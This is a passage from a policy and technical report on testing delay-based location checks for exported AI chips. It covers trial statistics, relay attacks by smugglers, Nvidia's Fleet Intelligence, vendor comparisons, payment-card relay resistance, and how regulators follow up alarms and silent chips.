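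Weinberg and colleagues used three landmarks on each continent to find which continent the server was on, then 25 randomly chosen landmarks on that continent to narrow its location to a region. They called a claim credible if the whole region lay inside the claimed country, false if none of it did, and uncertain if only part of it did.

At first, 995 of the 2,269 claims were uncertain. The researchers resolved 353 of them using lists of data centres and network records. For example, one region covered parts of Chile and Argentina, but its only data centres were in Chile. This method worked for 55% of the regions that crossed continents but only 23% of those that covered several countries on one continent, where smuggling investigators might most need an answer.

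The final count was 989 credible claims, 642 uncertain and 638 false. Between 28% and 56% of the claims were false, depending on how many of the uncertain ones were false. Weinberg and colleagues reported both extremes for each company. For one company, the share of true locations was 82% if every uncertain claim was true and 32% if every one was false. IPinfo's *Should You Trust Your VPN Location* later found a similar problem at 17 of 20 providers, using about 150,000 addresses.

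The 2018 study shows that timing can expose false location claims on a large scale, but it is a limited model for testing chips. The researchers did not know where the servers were, and the companies declined to explain the results, so the study cannot be used to calculate a false acceptance rate. The companies also had no particular reason to tamper with the timings, although Weinberg and colleagues point out that a proxy could lengthen or shorten them.

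Using lists of data centres to resolve uncertain cases would be unsafe against a smuggler, who could install chips in an unlisted building. An evaluator should report accepted, rejected and unresolved trials separately. If the verifier rejects 60 of 100 moved chips, accepts none and cannot decide about the other 40, a false acceptance rate of 0% is correct but omits the most important part of the result, the 40 unresolved trials.

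### What to measure

| Output | Measurement | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate | Decisions about chips at their declared sites | Rate for each site, network and workload |
| False acceptance rate by relay length | Decisions about relayed chips | Number accepted, number of trials and upper limit at each length |
| Hidden relay distance | Longest relay that passed and shortest length from which none passed | Both distances, the added delay and the assumed link speed |
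| Time to detection | Time from the start of the relay until the verifier flags the chip | Median, slowest case and share still undetected at the end |
| Response to silence | Time from the last valid reply until the verifier acts | The delay, the action taken and the effect on honest chips |

The evaluator tests only certain relay lengths, so the hidden relay distance will be reported as a range. If some 250 km relays pass and no 300 km relay does, the evaluator reports a distance between 250 and 300 km. A 300 km relay might still pass occasionally, so the evaluator also has to report the number of trials.

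If a month-long test catches 12 of 20 relayed chips, the average time to detection for those 12 would make detection look faster than it was, because it leaves out the eight that were still passing at the end. The evaluator can use the median over all 20, since more than half were caught, but should also report that 40% escaped detection for the whole month.

To test what happens when chips stop responding, the evaluator disconnects some chips that have been moved and some that have not, at times the verifier does not expect. ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines separate non-response rates for attacks and for honest users, so these cases still count in the results. For chips, the evaluator also needs to see how the verifier reacts. It might send an inspector after a day, or it might keep showing the last successful check for weeks.

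The Czech edition allows a public summary to leave out sensitive details, such as specific weaknesses. A laboratory could likewise publish the error rates and the operator's assumed resources, and give the full attack set-up only to the vendor and the verifier.

### Why an average can hide the worst attack

ISO/IEC 30107-3 calls for evaluators to rate each type of attack separately. To show why, it compares two systems tested against ten types of fake. The first detects every attempt with nine of the types and none with the tenth, an average of 90%. The second detects 85% of attempts with every type. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth type can defeat it every time.

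The standard's main error rate is the share of attacks of one type that the system wrongly treats as genuine. A second measure is the highest such rate among attack types within a stated "attack potential", which covers the attacker's knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. For a location check, the equivalent is the highest false acceptance rate among all the attacks available to the operator described in the claim. If a system stops every relay but accepts every copied key, its worst-case rate is 100% against an operator who can copy keys, however many relay trials the laboratory runs.

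Certification rules can still let a product pass when it is vulnerable to one type of attack. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (FIDO Alliance, 2025) governs how accredited laboratories test the fingerprint and face recognition used for logging in. According to its revision history, a January 2018 draft required acceptance rates below 20% for five of six attack types in one group and three of four in another, and below 50% for every type. A product could therefore have passed while accepting almost half of the attacks of one type. Later versions introduced limits of 15% and 7%, depending on the level of certification.

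An evaluator needs to treat relay length the same way as attack type. If an evaluator runs equal numbers of trials at 50, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 km, and the verifier accepts every 50 km relay and no others, the average false acceptance rate is 25%. Adding more trials at 2,000 km would lower the average without making the system any safer.

### How many trials?

If the true false acceptance rate is p, the chance of seeing no false acceptances in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

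p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 trials, this gives an upper limit of 0.99%, so a clean result is consistent with a true rate of zero or of just under 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials, a shortcut known as the Rule of 3, gives almost the same limit.

| Independent trials | False acceptances | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
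| 473 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The laboratory has to choose the number of trials in advance. Suppose it plans 299, the fewest that can support a 1% limit on false acceptances, but extends the test to 473 if it sees one false acceptance. A system with a true false-acceptance rate of exactly 1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because the extension gives it a second chance to pass.

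Showing that an attack works takes far fewer trials. If a relay passes in five out of five independent trials, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it would pass more than half the time.

The formula also helps estimate how reliable the VPN study was. Weinberg and colleagues first tested their method on 190 computers belonging to volunteers and paid contributors, and the final version produced a region containing the reported location every time. Taken at face value, that result implies a miss rate of at most 1.6%, or about 35 of the 2,269 servers, far fewer than the 638 false claims. But they had revised the method after seeing it fail on some of the same computers, so the true limit is probably higher.

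### Why trials at one site are not independent

Chips in one building share a network connection, a host design and usually the same landmarks. If a relay gets past the verifier once there, it will probably do so again. Let N be the total number of trials, m the number at each site, and ρ the correlation between trials at the same site. ρ is 0 if those trials are no more alike than trials at different sites, and 1 if they always have the same result. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent trials is

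N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The table applies it to 300 trials with no false acceptances.

| Trials | Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent trials | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at each of 300 sites | any | 300 | 1.0% |
| 30 at each of 10 sites | 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 30 at each of 10 sites | 1 | 10 | 26% |
| 300 at one site | 0.1 | 10 | 27% |
| 300 at one site | 1 | 1 | 95% |

If no spoofing attempt passes, the evaluator cannot estimate ρ, the correlation between trials at the same site, because the results don't vary. The evaluator can estimate it from trials with relays short enough that only some attempts pass. If all the passes come from two of the ten sites, for example, ρ is high.

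One weakness of Abdou and colleagues' experiment was that its 2,447 cases came from only 80 machines, each used in about 30 cases on average. Three machines had exceptionally long delays for unknown reasons, and each could cause errors in several triangles.

The laboratory would also have to test many sites to support any claim about sites in general. To be 95% confident that an attack works at fewer than 5% of sites, it would have to try the attack at 59 randomly chosen sites and see it fail at all of them. To be equally confident that the attack works at fewer than 10% of sites, it would need 29.

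Each combination of attack and relay length needs its own set of trials. If the verifier makes one decision per chip each week, 30 chips take ten weeks to provide 300 trials at a single length. The laboratory can save time by quickly testing many lengths to find where acceptances stop, then running a full set of new trials at one or two lengths near that point.

Honest chips need even more trials, because the permitted error rate is lower. The Czech edition recommends more honest trials than the Rule of 30 requires. Under that rule, an evaluator who has seen at least 30 errors can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. At a false rejection rate of 0.1%, the evaluator needs about 30,000 decisions to see 30 errors. If the verifier makes a decision about each chip every hour, 45 chips provide 30,240 decisions in four weeks. But one network fault could cause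 all 30 errors, so the evaluator has to check how they are spread over sites and days.

### Attacks that nobody tried

A pass applies only to the attacks tested, at the strength the laboratory used. The biometric testing standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 says that error rates for one set of fakes cannot be assumed to hold for another, and that different laboratories may not reproduce each other's results. It estimates that existing materials alone could produce tens of thousands of types of fake fingerprint. Relays are easier to cover because a single number, the added delay, describes most of their effect on timing. Tampering with firmware, keys or calibration cannot be measured on a single scale in this way.

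Testing each attack separately can also miss combinations that work. Suppose a threshold leaves room for a 200 km relay. A 300 km relay fails on its own, and slowing the calibration by 1 millisecond achieves nothing while the chip is still at its declared site, but an operator who does both passes the check.

Penetration testing, in which evaluators vary the attacks to look for weaknesses, is a partial remedy. The biometric evaluation standard ISO/IEC 19989-3 (2020) covers it and also sets minimum test sizes. A chip laboratory could give a specialist team a fixed budget and let it combine methods within the claim's limits. If the team finds no weaknesses, the report should state the team's skills, equipment and weeks of work. The laboratory cannot calculate a false acceptance rate from that result, because the team did not choose its attacks at random from everything an operator might try.

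An update can also invalidate a passing result. The biometric standard warns that even slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. For a location check, even an improvement can do this. If new firmware signs replies 1 millisecond faster but the threshold stays the same, the distance a relay can hide grows by 100 km. After any change to the firmware, driver, landmarks or network route, the evaluator should measure honest replies again and repeat the relay trials on both sides of the old limit.

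## How can systems that vendors build differently be compared?

A regulator can compare two vendors' systems only if someone measures the same quantity on both under the same conditions. Nobody has done this yet. Nvidia appears to be the only chip vendor with a location tool in wide use, and it has published no figures on how well the tool resists a dishonest operator.

### What Fleet Intelligence does

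Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, began as a way for customers to monitor their own chips. In December 2025 Nvidia announced it as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves, and said that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. China's cybersecurity regulator had already called Nvidia in for questioning about backdoors. The service was generally available by May 2026, and *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) notes that it is free.

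The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on the host computer and sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud service. These readings are called telemetry. Nvidia's developer blog also describes an integrity check, which runs daily or on demand:

1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The GPU signs the measurements, using certificates on the device that trace back to Nvidia.
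3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with the values it expects.
4. The attestation service returns a pass or a fail, and the customer sees the result on a dashboard.

Passing the check is good evidence that a genuine GPU with unaltered firmware signed the measurements, but it is evidence of where the GPU was only if the check also has a time limit.

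Press reports say Fleet Intelligence does measure delay. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a Reuters story from December 2025, an Nvidia official said the software would time communication with Nvidia's own servers. The official expected it to locate chips about as well as other internet services do. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* also describes a combination of telemetry and latency (network delay).

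Nvidia's technical documentation does not explain this method. The *Configuration* page lists everything the agent can monitor, from clock speeds to network connections, and includes no latency or location test. The release notes, *Fleet Intelligence*, mention latency once, in connection with the flow of data to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia could still be timing the agent's messages at its own end, which the agent's settings would not show.

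The release notes also mention a location field but don't explain how the service fills it in. Nvidia documents only one source of location information, which is the customer. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, customers group their machines into "compute zones", which can be data centres, states or countries. Nvidia's *Inventory* guide explains that in later versions the agent supplies the zone, using a label that the customer gives it when enrolling the machine. An operator who moved a machine could presumably keep the old label.

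Since version 1.5, customers have also been able to request an inventory report that Nvidia signs. The signature shows that the report came from Nvidia and that nobody has altered it since. If a location in the report came from the customer's label, the signature does not make that location more reliable.

### The November 2026 requirement

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", companies outside the United States that rent out GPUs. Nvidia said the tool covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs and lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by BIS, the agency that enforces export controls. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the wider compliance overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition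 to tighter controls. The same month, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, from Tom's Hardware, relayed a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

Some sellers may welcome the requirement. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which has a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped customers get approval for GPUs.

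Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not given a start date, a list of covered chips or the consequences of refusing. Nvidia also has not said how many of its GPUs are deployed, so the 100,000 cannot be expressed as a share of the total. For a rough sense of scale, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, although such estimates are very uncertain.

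The signed integrity check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The agent can also monitor older chips, including the Hopper generation's H100 and H200, but without that check Nvidia has to rely more heavily on what the operator's own host reports.

Customers can also switch off the integrity check, which runs every 24 hours by default, or set it to run as often as every five minutes. That is reasonable for a voluntary monitoring tool, but a mandatory one would need a rule that treats a missing check as a failure.

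Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). To assess its resistance to spoofing, an evaluator would need to know:

- whether the GPU has to sign its reply before the clock stops
- where Nvidia's timing servers are
- what delay the service accepts, and how many honest chips exceed it
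- whether the service also uses the host's internet address or the customer's label
- how the service performed in any trials with relayed chips.

Nvidia does not appear to have published any of this, so outsiders have no basis yet for judging whether the system would perform well in a test.

### Prototypes and proposals from others

The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* cites a demonstration of delay-based verification on Nvidia H100s. This may be the prototype that Avellar and Grunewald call rudimentary. The demonstration suggests that Hopper chips can support such a check in some form, even though Fleet Intelligence does not attest them. Neither source gives results for relayed chips.

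AMD, Intel, Google and the Chinese chipmakers do not appear to have announced a comparable location service. AMD and Intel processors can already sign attestations, which such a service would need, but both companies would still have to add landmarks, a time limit and a rule for accepting or rejecting the result.

The advocacy group American Security Fund and GeoComply, which sells location checks for phones and computers, propose a system for AI chips in *The Chip Security Act* (2026). Each chip would have a private key that nobody can extract, and trusted "Ground Truth" servers would time its signed replies. The servers would also time one another, so that a server in the wrong place would stand out.

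ASF and GeoComply call it "physically impossible" for an operator to make a chip seem nearer to a server than it is. This is a vendor's claim, and they give no test data. It is correct if the signing key is secure and the distance bound assumes that signals travel at the vacuum speed of light and allows no more than the minimum signing time. But they also describe estimating distance from delay, on the grounds that internet signals travel at "predictable speeds". An operator with a faster link than the estimate assumes could make a chip appear closer. GeoComply says its technology is on more than 200 million devices, but those deployments are not evidence of how it would perform on AI chips.

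Caspia Technologies takes a different approach. Its co-founder, Mark Tehranipoor, told Semiconductor Engineering that the company's technology pings neighbouring systems and detects if one of them moves away. He acknowledges that this shows only that the systems are together. An operator who moved all of them together would pass, so the method would need at least one outside landmark before anyone could compare it with the others.

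### Placing the designs on common axes

Most of these designs fall into four groups. The table describes one example of each: Fleet Intelligence for host software, the unsigned outline that builds on the IAPS paper for chip firmware, a Rambus proposal for a separate security processor, and 5G CATS for an in-package radio.

| Design | Where the timed path ends | Where the key is | Who runs the landmarks | How often checks run |
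|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host software | Undisclosed, possibly in the host's program | In the GPU, for the integrity check | Nvidia | Integrity check daily by default; timing undisclosed |
| Chip firmware | In the GPU, after passing through the host | In the GPU | Rented servers under a trusted organisation | Repeatedly, over hours or days |
| Separate security processor | In the security processor | In the security processor | Operators of trusted, authenticated servers | At each startup |
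| In-package radio | In the chip package | In the chip package | A mobile carrier | Before each permission to compute runs out |

A delay-based check measures the distance to whichever component is at the end of the timed path. If a program on the host answers the landmark and the GPU signs something later, an operator could move the GPU without changing the measured time.

Firmware can bring the GPU into the timed exchange, but the exchange still needs the host. According to the outline, most GPUs cannot run the network protocol, so the host's processor has to run it for them. That processor should pass on only messages the GPU has signed, and must not be able to copy the GPU's credentials. Some newer products put the processor and GPU close together, which limits how far apart an operator can move them.

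Rambus's security processor runs its own networking software, so the timed messages should depend less on the host's networking software. An in-package radio avoids the host's network connection but needs extra hardware. Mike Borza of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that locating chips by radio would raise power use and require "huge amounts of software". He was discussing systems that rely on maps of Wi-Fi and Bluetooth transmitters, so his concerns would only partly apply to a radio that exchanges timed messages with one base station.

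How often a system checks a chip's location affects how long an operator has to keep up a deception. A check at startup is useful because moving a chip normally means switching it off. But once the chip has passed, the operator doesn't need the relay again until the next restart, which may be months away. With hourly checks, the relay has to work all the time. A comparison therefore has to cover a fixed period of operation, such as a month, as well as a single check.

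### Why kilometres of error do not compare

Vendors and researchers usually describe location systems by their error in kilometres. Voltgrid News, citing another outlet's account of CSET's work, reports a best-case accuracy of about 20 miles (32 km) for delay-based checks. The Nvidia official compared the company's tool with other internet services without naming them, and the VerLoc prototype had a median error of 60 km on a live network. These three descriptions cannot be ranked against one another because they use different measures.

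Even comparing two medians could be misleading, because a vendor can reduce its error by placing landmarks close to its test machines, without changing its chips. In RIPE's public measurement network, where many test machines had a landmark nearby, the median error was only 6 km.

The location error can also fall without the system becoming harder to spoof. Suppose a vendor supplements its delay measurements with a database that maps internet addresses to locations. The database corrects many of the errors that bad network routes cause, so the estimates improve for chips whose operators are honest. But if an operator moves a chip and leaves a server with the same address at the approved site, the database will still place the chip there.

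### A measure that works for every design

Hidden relay distance is easier to compare because every design converts the operator's advantage into time. Let T(f) be the acceptance threshold at which the verifier rejects a share f of honest chips. With t₀ and s as before (the fastest honest round trip and the time an operator could save elsewhere), the hidden relay distance becomes

d(f) = v × (T(f) − t₀ + s) ÷ 2

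Variation in the host, the signature or the radio's waiting time increases T(f) − t₀. An evaluator can compare the results without knowing which of these caused the increase.

The comparison is fair only if the evaluator fixes the other conditions:

- **The false rejection rate.** Every system gets the threshold that rejects the same share of honest chips, counting retries in the same way.
- **The landmarks.** Every system uses the same servers, network routes and test sites, so a vendor gets no credit for a better network.
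- **The relay rig.** The same equipment adds the same delays to every system, with the same assumed speed for the link.
- **The operator's resources.** If one vendor's trials allow a faster host or an overclocked chip, so must the others'.

The position of the relay rig can reverse the result. If the evaluator puts it between the landmark and the host, a system that times only the host will detect the added delay and appear to resist relays. A real operator would leave the host in place and put the long link between the host and the GPU, where the same system would not detect a relay of any length. The evaluator therefore has to leave a server at the approved site and add the delay between that server and the genuine chip.

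Some vendors may not let outsiders run their protocol on shared landmarks, or may keep their threshold secret. The evaluator can still increase the relay delay until the vendor's verifier stops accepting the chip. Where possible, it is better to run the trials on both the vendor's landmarks and the shared ones. If a relay can go undetected over 200 km with the vendor's landmarks but over 600 km with the shared ones, much of the system's apparent strength comes from the vendor's landmark network and may not carry over to another country.

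An in-package radio cannot communicate directly with an ordinary internet landmark, so its test cannot exactly match that of a system that uses such landmarks. The evaluator could measure the radio through a base station at the same test site and report the result separately. The 260 km figure for 5G CATS comes from simulation, so it should not go in the same table as field results from another system.

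### An invented example with two vendors

Suppose two vendors, A and B, submit their systems for testing at the data centre in Kulai. All the figures in this example are invented.

Vendor A uses host software. Its landmarks ping the host from several directions, and the system combines the delays with an address database to estimate a location. Separately, the GPU must return a signed reply within a time limit. Vendor B uses a security processor that answers each challenge with a short authenticated code. Vendor B uses no address database, and its location estimates are rough.

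| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Median location error for honest chips | 15 km | 90 km |
| Fastest honest signed reply | 6.0 ms | 1.5 ms |
| Threshold that rejects 0.1% of honest chips | 14.0 ms | 2.7 ms |
| Hidden relay distance over ordinary fibre | 800 km | 120 km |
| Hidden relay distance at the vacuum speed of light | 1,200 km | 180 km |

Vendor A's system is six times as accurate, but an operator could hide a fibre relay almost seven times as long from it. It estimates the location of the host, which stays at Kulai, so the estimate remains accurate to about 15 km even after the GPU has been moved. Only the time limit on the signed reply restricts where the GPU can be, and that limit has to be loose because the time taken by the host and the signature varies so much.

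The evaluator also has to check which false rejection rate each vendor used. Suppose the systems perform as follows at other thresholds:

| Honest chips rejected | Vendor A's hidden relay distance | Vendor B's hidden relay distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 800 km | 120 km |
| 1% | 500 km | 90 km |
| 5% | 100 km | 60 km |

Vendor A could truthfully advertise 100 km and Vendor B 120 km, even though Vendor B's system leaves less room for a relay at any given rate of rejecting honest chips. Vendor A's figure would apply only if the verifier rejected one honest chip in 20.

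The importance of the difference between the two systems depends on the site and the licence. Kulai is more than 1,900 km from mainland China and Hainan, so a relay could not hide a chip in either place from either system. If the licence covered only Malaysia, Vendor A's system could miss a chip in Medan, Indonesia, about 590 km away, but Vendor B's would catch it. Dubai is about 150 km from Iran, so even Vendor B's system would be adequate there only against relays using ordinary fibre. That assumes its timings vary no more in Dubai than in Kulai, which a separate test would have to confirm.

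### When a vendor declares how fast its chip is

A vendor may ask the verifier to subtract the chip's processing time before calculating a distance. Overstating this time makes the chip appear closer than it is.

In another invented example, vendors C and D sell chips that can both sign a reply in 1 millisecond, but Vendor C declares a signing time of 1 millisecond and Vendor D declares 4. Each promises that its verifier accepts only chips within 200 km. At the vacuum speed of light, a signal takes 1.33 milliseconds to travel 200 km and back, so Vendor C's verifier accepts replies that take up to 2.33 milliseconds and Vendor D's accepts up to 5.33. Because Vendor D overstated its signing time, its chip has 4.33 milliseconds left for travel after signing, enough to answer from 650 km away, which is 450 km beyond the promised limit.

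Vendor D may not have lied about its processing time. Engineers often quote a typical or maximum time because customers want to know how long they might have to wait, but a distance bound needs the minimum. A vendor also has a commercial reason to prefer the longer figure, since it makes chips that are where their owners say they are less likely to fail the check.

The evaluator can measure a chip's minimum reply time by connecting a landmark directly to it with a short cable and timing many replies while the chip is idle and running at the fastest settings an operator could use. The evaluator should test many chips, because some are faster than others. If 1% of chips are unusually fast, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing them all, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. The true minimum could still be lower than the fastest measured time, because an operator might find faster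 settings.

The verifier can avoid relying on the vendor's stated processing time by not subtracting it from the measured delay. For the 10-microsecond code in 5G CATS, this loosens the distance bound by only 1.5 km. For a signed report that takes 7 milliseconds, close to the figure for AMD's security processor, it loosens the bound by 1,050 km. The verifier therefore hardly needs to trust the vendor's figure when the timed step is very short, an advantage that an ordinary accuracy test would not show.

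### How payment cards deal with different speeds

Payment cards have a similar problem, because one shop's card reader has to work with fast and slow cards from many issuers. EMV, the technical standard behind most bank cards, includes a relay-resistance protocol for Mastercard's contactless payments. It works roughly as follows:

1. The reader sends the card a random number and starts timing.
2. The card replies with a random number of its own and three declared figures: its minimum and maximum processing times, and an estimate of how long its reply takes to transmit.
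3. The reader subtracts the transmission time and compares the remainder with the card's declared range, plus an allowance for error. If the reply is too slow, the reader can try again, up to three attempts in all.
4. Later in the transaction, the card signs data that include the random numbers and the declared figures. This prevents someone who relays the messages from changing the figures unnoticed.

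The reader therefore checks each card against the maximum response time that card declares. This keeps slow cards usable, but it does not make all cards equally resistant to relays. Suppose one card takes 10 milliseconds and declares a maximum of 12, while another takes 20 and declares a maximum of 40. If the reader allows 5 milliseconds beyond the declared maximum, the first card leaves 7 milliseconds for a relay and the second leaves 25. For an AI chip, those margins would hide a relay over 700 km and 2,500 km of fibre, respectively.

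The signature on a card's declared figures protects against a thief who relays someone else's card, and who did not choose those figures and cannot alter them. With an AI chip, the opponent is the operator, who also cannot alter a figure that the vendor has signed. But the operator can benefit if the vendor set the figure too high, and may be able to make the chip run faster than the vendor expected.

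The protocol's lower limit on reply time would not solve this. An EMV reader stops the transaction if a reply arrives sooner than the declared minimum allows, which can reveal an overstated minimum when the card is nearby. But if an operator uses a relay, the link's delay takes up the saved time, so the reply does not arrive too early.

A system for AI chips could adopt the signed figures, with a separate figure for each chip model and firmware version, and have a laboratory check them. The laboratory would also need to publish how much relay delay each model still allows. Otherwise, two chips could pass the same protocol but offer very different levels of protection.

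### What CSET's four criteria leave unmeasured

Researchers at CSET judged location methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote CSET's report, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and delay-based checks, which CSET calls "ping-based", currently meet all four criteria. GPS, video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory management tools and methods based on network addresses and connections fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

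It isn't clear which of these categories Fleet Intelligence belongs to. If its location data come from the customer's labels, it is an inventory tool with a signed identity check. If Nvidia times a reply that the GPU has to sign, it is a delay-based system. Taking the four words in their ordinary sense, the public evidence supports different conclusions on each:

| Criterion | Evidence on Fleet Intelligence | What a comparison would still need |
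|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | Nvidia signs inventory reports on request, but has not explained the source of the location | A way for an outsider to recalculate the result from the timings |
| Accurate | An Nvidia official compared it with other internet services | Error rates at surveyed sites, using shared landmarks |
| Secure | Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips sign proof of their identity and firmware | Hidden relay distance, and the cost of extracting a key |
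| Repeatable | The integrity check can run every day or more often | The share of honest chips that fail over a month, and the response to missed checks |

The criteria were useful for choosing between broad methods, such as GPS and timed replies, but they are less useful for choosing between two systems of the same kind. Vendors A and B both use delay, sign their replies and can repeat the check, so both might count as secure. A yes-or-no answer would not show the difference between 120 km and 800 km of hidden relay. The criteria also do not set a false rejection rate, so a vendor could meet the accuracy requirement at one threshold and the security requirement at another.

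CSET recommends that regulators begin with a flexible period in which each responsible company uses the form of location verification it prefers. BIS could then require particular methods or keep the choice open. Results from the flexible period would be comparable only if BIS set the same false rejection rate, landmarks and relay trials for every company before the period began. If each company chose its own, BIS could have several years of results and still not know which system was hardest to spoof.

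## How much does a passed test tell an export regulator?

Suppose a system does well in the laboratory and catches 99% of relayed chips. What that is worth to a regulator depends on two further things: whether anyone follows up when a chip stops answering, and whether anyone acts on an alarm. A smuggler can either relay a chip's replies or let the chip go silent, and will presumably choose the safer option. Let s be the chance that the check catches a relay, i the chance that officials investigate the alarm, and g the chance that they investigate a silent chip. The smuggler's risk is then

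the smaller of s × i and g

If the check flags 99% of spoofing attempts, and officials investigate half of all alarms but only 5% of chips that stop responding, a smuggler will disconnect the chip rather than spoof its location, and will face a 5% risk of investigation. Improving the check to 99.9% would not change that risk. Investigating 40% of unresponsive chips would raise it to 40% with the same check.

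Even when a chip is in the right place, a timed reply cannot show who is using it. This matters because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule behind the new licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries, also restricts exports to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China.

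### Chips that cannot answer

According to Transformer, investigations have found that smuggling typically happens in transit. Grunewald describes a common pattern in which a shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The operator never installs these chips at their declared site, so they never undergo a location check.

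To notice chips that never reply, the regulator needs a list of every chip sold and a deadline for each chip's first reply, perhaps 60 days after export. Without a deadline, the regulator can't tell a chip already running in China from one still in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of chips and owners, but doubt that every foreign government and re-exporter would cooperate.

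Trackers can cover part of this gap. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that American authorities secretly placed location trackers in shipments they considered high-risk. But a tracker follows only the object it is attached to, which may be just the packaging. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* also describes gangs that fake GPS signals and send stolen hardware to China.

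Installed chips also stop responding for legitimate reasons, such as hardware failure. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips in which the data centre replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose 450 chips a year, or about nine a week. A smuggler could therefore report a few missing chips as broken. At a site with 1,000 chips, five failures in a year would be normal, but 50 would stand out.

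The regulator could ask owners to send in the broken chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests, which would give an owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship a particular chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Staff could test a working chip's signature, but a broken chip cannot produce one. They would have to rely on its markings, and a smuggler can move a serial number from one chip to another.

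Some data centres keep their machines off the internet. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says in a fact sheet on an earlier version of the bill that these sites could comply through on-site audits or through certification by an American-headquartered company that controls the chips. A good result in timing trials is irrelevant to these sites. If the audits were easier to pass than the timed check, smugglers would have a reason to claim their sites are offline.

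The consequences of not responding should grow with time. A regulator might send a query after a week, order an inspection after a month, and then refuse further licences. The November rule mentions stronger measures against foreigners who help others evade it, including temporary export bans and the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to listed parties. Neither measure would have much effect on a shell company that has already disappeared, so the penalty also has to reach a company that expects to buy again, such as the shell company's distributor.

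### One false alarm per thousand chips

Suppose a regulator monitors 100,000 honest chips and the check wrongly flags 0.1% of them in each period, producing 100 false alarms. Whether this is a lot depends on how many diverted chips are also in the fleet. In the table, the check is assumed to flag 90% of the diverted chips.

| Diverted chips (assumed) | Diverted chips flagged | Honest chips flagged | Share of alarms that are genuine |
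|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 100 | 99% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025, but that total does not show how many diverted chips a particular monitored fleet would contain. Grunewald told Transformer that smuggled shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000, so a single shipment could move a fleet from the top row to the bottom one.

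How often the check runs matters as much as its false-alarm rate. If a weekly check produces 100 independent false alarms each time, it will flag about 5,070 different honest chips over a year. A daily check that produces 100 each time will flag about 30,600. With 100 diverted chips in the fleet and weekly checks, only about 2% of the chips flagged during the year would be diverted.

Waiting for a second alarm greatly reduces false alarms. The chance that the check flags an honest chip two weeks running is one in a million, so only about five honest chips a year would be flagged twice in a row, while 81 of the 100 diverted chips would be flagged in both of the first two weeks. This calculation also assumes independent errors. A bad network route can make every chip at a site fail for weeks, and a second alarm would then add little evidence.

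The same arithmetic shows how much a pass lowers the chance that a chip has been diverted. With 1,000 diverted chips in the fleet, a chip picked at random has a 1% chance of being diverted, which falls to 0.1% if it passes. If smugglers use relays good enough that the check flags only 10% of diverted chips, a pass lowers the chance only to 0.9%, and the regulator learns almost nothing from it.

### Inspectors can be deceived too

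The Super Micro case shows how an inspection, the obvious way to follow up an alarm, can fail. The conspirators' dummy servers allegedly carried copied serial numbers, so an inspector who only compared stickers with a list would have found no mismatch. One of the three accused, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the scheme involved $2.5 billion. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges.

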